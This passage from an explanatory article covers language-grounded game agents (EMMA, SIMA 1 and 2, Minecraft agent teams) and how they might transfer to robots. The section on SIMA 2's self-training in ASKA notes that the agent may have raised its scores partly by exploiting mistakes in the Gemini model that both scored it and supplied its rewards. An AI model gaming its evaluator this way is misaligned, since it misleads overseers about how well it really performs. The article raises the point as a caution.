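| "The aircraft has the secret papers" | 1 | 11% | message |
| "The hound is the vital target" | 0 | 4% | goal |

The symbol's new vector is mostly the vector for "enemy", so the rest of the network only has to learn to avoid enemies and doesn't need a separate policy for wizards. At the start of training the weights are arbitrary, so the agent sometimes walks into the wizard and gets a reward of −1. Training then adjusts the queries, keys and values along with the policy.

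Hanjie and colleagues didn't tell the agent which word matched which symbol because they wanted it to learn this by acting. But an agent can also learn the matches by counting how often words and symbols occur together. If planes appear alongside every other kind of object in training, the plane's symbol is the only one that is always present when the manual mentions an aircraft. The researchers therefore made some groups of objects, such as a mage, an orb and a sword, always appear together, so the word "mage" occurred equally often with all three symbols. To learn which symbol is the mage, the agent has to touch one, receive the message and connect this with the manual's sentence saying that the mage has the message.

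The table shows how often four models won in the second of three stages, where the characters and objects can move.

| Model | Training, varied groups | Training, inseparable groups | Test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs words and symbols by counting | 85% | 22% | 41% |
| The model from RTFM, adapted | 95% | 94% | 0.3% |
| EMMA | 96% | 95% | 85% |
| Receives the correct pairings | 96% | 94% | 87% |

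Counting failed on the inseparable groups, as intended. The adapted RTFM model won nearly all its training games but almost none of the test games, in which every message carrier and every goal had a role it had never had in training. The model had memorised roles instead of using the text to identify them, another shortcut that is visible only when the test differs from training.

EMMA did poorly in the last stage, where a game might contain two mages, one chasing the agent and one fleeing, and the agent could learn which was the enemy only from the manual. EMMA won 10% of these test games, compared with 80% for the model given the correct pairings and 84% for expert human players. The difficulty was therefore mostly in connecting "fleeing" with a change of position over several moments. EMMA also had trouble with negation. When some of the sentences took the form "the mage is not the message",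 it won 59% of test games in the second stage, with large differences between runs.

### From symbols to screens

A player of a commercial game sees only a screen, not symbols. Abi Raad and colleagues at Google DeepMind built SIMA 1, an agent that takes the screen image and an instruction and outputs key presses and mouse movements. They trained it on recordings of people playing, mostly with instructions that take under ten seconds to carry out, such as "go to your ship".

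Abi Raad and colleagues tested whether the agent used the words it was given. If a scene contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, the agent can guess the task without an instruction, so they recommend giving several different instructions from the same starting point. In many tasks in their research environments, touching the wrong object counted as an immediate failure. In some tests they interrupted the agent with a new goal, much as a teacher does by saying "no, the blue one", to see whether it switched.

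SIMA 1 also used guidance at run time to follow instructions more closely. Like CAG for robots, this guidance can strengthen a shortcut as well, so it doesn't replace the tests.

### How SIMA 2 learned

SIMA 2 has the same interface, but its core is Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (*SIMA 2*, 2025) trained it further on a mixture of gameplay and ordinary Gemini training data. The model writes its actions as text, which software converts into mouse movements, mouse clicks and presses of any of 96 keys. It can also write replies to the player and private notes to itself.

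Most of the training data came from paid participants, and the researchers recorded it in two ways. In the first, one person played freely and described the actions afterwards. In the second, a "Setter" watched the screen and gave live instructions to a "Solver", who controlled the character.

The Setter should give the instruction before the Solver acts, because a description written afterwards had no influence on what the player did. If a player wandering through a forest happens to find and pick raspberries, and later labels the recording "collect raspberries", an agent trained on it learns to pair those words with wandering. If the Setter asks for raspberries first, the Solver looks for a bush and walks to it, so the recording shows how someone acts on the words. The Setter can also ask for something the Solver would not otherwise have done. This should make the instruction more informative,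 for the same reason that a robot learns more from words when one scene appears with several tasks.

People rarely explain their reasoning while they play, so the researchers had a larger model, Gemini Pro, add reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good recordings. The recordings also included moments when the character does nothing, to teach the agent to stop when it has finished.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. Each task consisted of a saved game, an instruction and a function that tested for success. Participants suggested many of the tasks by exploring a random point in a game and noting what someone could do from there. The researchers removed tasks that a person couldn't finish in the time allowed.

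### Who decides whether it succeeded?

Bolton and colleagues judged the agent's attempts in three ways. In research environments and Minecraft, a program read the game's record of where things were and what the agent had collected. For most commercial games, software read the text on the screen, such as a message that the player has picked up wood, or checked pixel colours and key presses. When neither was possible, five people watched a video of the attempt and rated it.

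Checking the game's state is exact but requires access to that state. Checking the on-screen text can miss anything the game doesn't show in text, and an agent might also trigger a message by accident. Some tests therefore required the text to stay on the screen for several seconds, and others allowed the agent only a few more actions after finishing. Human raters can judge a request like "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", but they are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree.

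### What the researchers measured

In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced human players under the same time limits. The limits somewhat favored the agent, because some tasks allowed only three seconds. People often ran out of time, and they did better without the limits.

SIMA 2 performed nearly as well as people at interacting with things and at finding and moving objects, but it was weaker at gathering resources and at combat. Hunting a deer in the Viking game Valheim, for instance, usually requires crouching, approaching from downwind and attacking quickly, so an agent may know which deer the user means and still fail to catch it.

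The researchers also tested SIMA 2 in two games it had not trained on. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 managed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. In ASKA, another Viking game, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up something right beside it. SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games. People who had never played the games succeeded on their first attempts in 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of sampled ASKA tasks. Bolton and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from comparing people with the agents, because people tended to run out of time, whereas the agents explored badly.

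ASKA is probably a better test of grounding in a new world than Minecraft. The internet is full of writing about Minecraft, so Gemini had already learned many of the game's names and rules, while ASKA became available only in June 2024.

Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the automatically judged tasks and Gemini Pro in 7.0%. Bolton and colleagues concluded that models don't learn to act in such worlds from pictures and text alone. That was true of those models but may not be true of newer ones, because GPT-6 Astra has since controlled simulated robots with its weights unchanged. The extra training also lowered SIMA 2's score by 15% on a mathematics test and by almost 20% on a science test, relative to the original model.

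### What they demonstrated

Much of the evidence that SIMA 2 responds well to plain language comes from individual examples, without success rates. A player in the space game No Man's Sky asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of. The agent walked to one, read the text on the screen and replied that they seemed to be plants containing carbon. When asked to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red one. It also followed instructions in French, German and Chinese, although its gameplay data was in English.

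A player can draw on the screen to show SIMA 2 what they mean instead of describing it. In one example, the agent was given a sketch of a tree, then found a tree in the game and chopped it down. Drawing could help with places that are hard to describe, such as a spot on bare ground. SIMA 2 can also ask a question when a request is ambiguous, but the examples don't show how often it does this and how often it guesses.

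Researchers also guided the agent through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a game it had not trained on. It read the prompts "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen and worked out that it had to hold down the left mouse button. Menus and prompts make grounding easier as well as harder, since they often label a game's objects and explain its controls, which seldom happens in a kitchen.

### Practising without a teacher

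In ASKA, SIMA 2 also learned from tasks that no person had written. One Gemini model proposed a task based on the current situation, SIMA 2 attempted it, and another Gemini model scored a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The researchers had adjusted the scoring prompt so that the scores would agree with people's preferences between pairs of attempts. They then trained SIMA 2 on its own scored attempts.

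The first test of the improvement was a fixed list of tasks. SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed them all, and its average score exceeded that of experienced players. However, the model that scored the agent had also supplied its rewards, so the scores could have risen partly because the agent learned to exploit that model's mistakes.

A second test is more convincing because it measured progress in the game itself. Gemini also proposed the tasks, and the agent practised gathering, building and using ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu. Researchers then gave it step-by-step instructions in a new game. It built a shelter within an hour, which neither SIMA 1 nor the original SIMA 2 managed.

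### Game agents in 2026

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents, which did not look at a screen, wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. As far as the researchers know, no AI agents had finished Minecraft on their own before.

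The agents controlled their characters through Mineflayer, a library of ready-made functions. CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana*, a news report on the experiment, notes that Mineflayer supplies structured information about the surroundings that a human player doesn't get in the same form. In this respect the agents were similar to SHRDLU, which had a database of blocks. The report also notes that the experiment was a single run on the Easy setting. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can turn one short goal into thousands of steps, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could find a tree in an image. *Jev*, a fast game-playing system described in *Player-1* (2026), likewise works from a text description of the game's state.

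*NitroGen* (2026) learned from 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. In unfamiliar games, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. But it maps images to actions and takes no instructions.

In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), a coding agent writes small games, instructions for them and programs that check success. It also writes scripted experts that read the game's exact state and solve each task through ordinary keyboard and mouse actions. The model that learns from these experts gets only the screen and the instruction. The paper reports that the model follows instructions well, including across game engines, without any recordings of human players. In principle, such a generator could also pair each scene with many different requests, which training against shortcuts requires.

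### What carries over to robots

Bolton and colleagues hope that skills from games will eventually transfer to robots, but they did not test SIMA 2 on one. Their closest test used Genie 3, a model that generates realistic-looking worlds a user can move through. SIMA 2 could find its way to places described to it in these worlds. After practising in generated city scenes, it also scored higher on most tasks in natural landscapes, though a Gemini model again did the scoring. Google has since released a preview of Genie 4. *Google DeepMind dévoile en aperçu de recherche Genie 4* reports Google's claim that Gemini 3.8 Flash can pursue goals in Genie 4's worlds and check whether each action worked.

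Finding things from a description seems the skill most likely to transfer from games to robots. Grasping them seems less likely to transfer, because games simplify it. To pick berries, the player turns the character toward them and presses a key, and the game does the rest. A robot has to close its fingers around a mug that can slip. GPT-6 Astra's results with simulated robots showed the same difference between finding and grasping.

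Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, called playing in real time from images alone "hard mode". NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* reports that he also considers the real world both harder and easier than games. The real world may be easier partly because mugs look much the same in every kitchen and obey the same physics, while each game has its own objects and rules.

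SIMA 2's pairing of a fast model with a slower one would also suit a robot. The small model reacts quickly, and the researchers sometimes added the slower Gemini Pro to watch the recent video and send the small model instructions. Hi Robot has a similar planner above its policy. The interruption test also applies to robots, since someone at home can make a new request halfway through a task, but there is no on-screen text to confirm that the mug is on the shelf.

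### Following a player is not learning from one

Google DeepMind's announcement *SIMA 2* (2025) calls the agent an interactive gaming companion. Such a companion can follow instructions without learning from them. When a player tells SIMA 2 to fetch wood, the words become part of its input and affect what it does next, but its weights stay the same. It also has a short memory, because a longer one would slow its reactions. If a player explains that "home" means the hut by the river, SIMA 2 may act on this for a while and then forget it.

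Adding Gemini Pro helped within a session, because it keeps a written summary of what has happened. In one demonstration, a player told the combined agent to do the opposite of every later instruction. It then went left when told to go right and stayed on the ground when told to jump. This is closer to teaching, because one instruction changed how the agent handled later ones. A summary could also store the meaning of "home", but the demonstration doesn't show whether the agent could still use it the next day.

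SIMA 2 acquired lasting skills in ASKA, but Gemini chose the tasks and judged the attempts, and researchers ran the training. The people whose instructions shaped the original agent had also received tutorials on the controls and on how to label recordings or give instructions. A player at home has no such preparation and cannot start another round of training.
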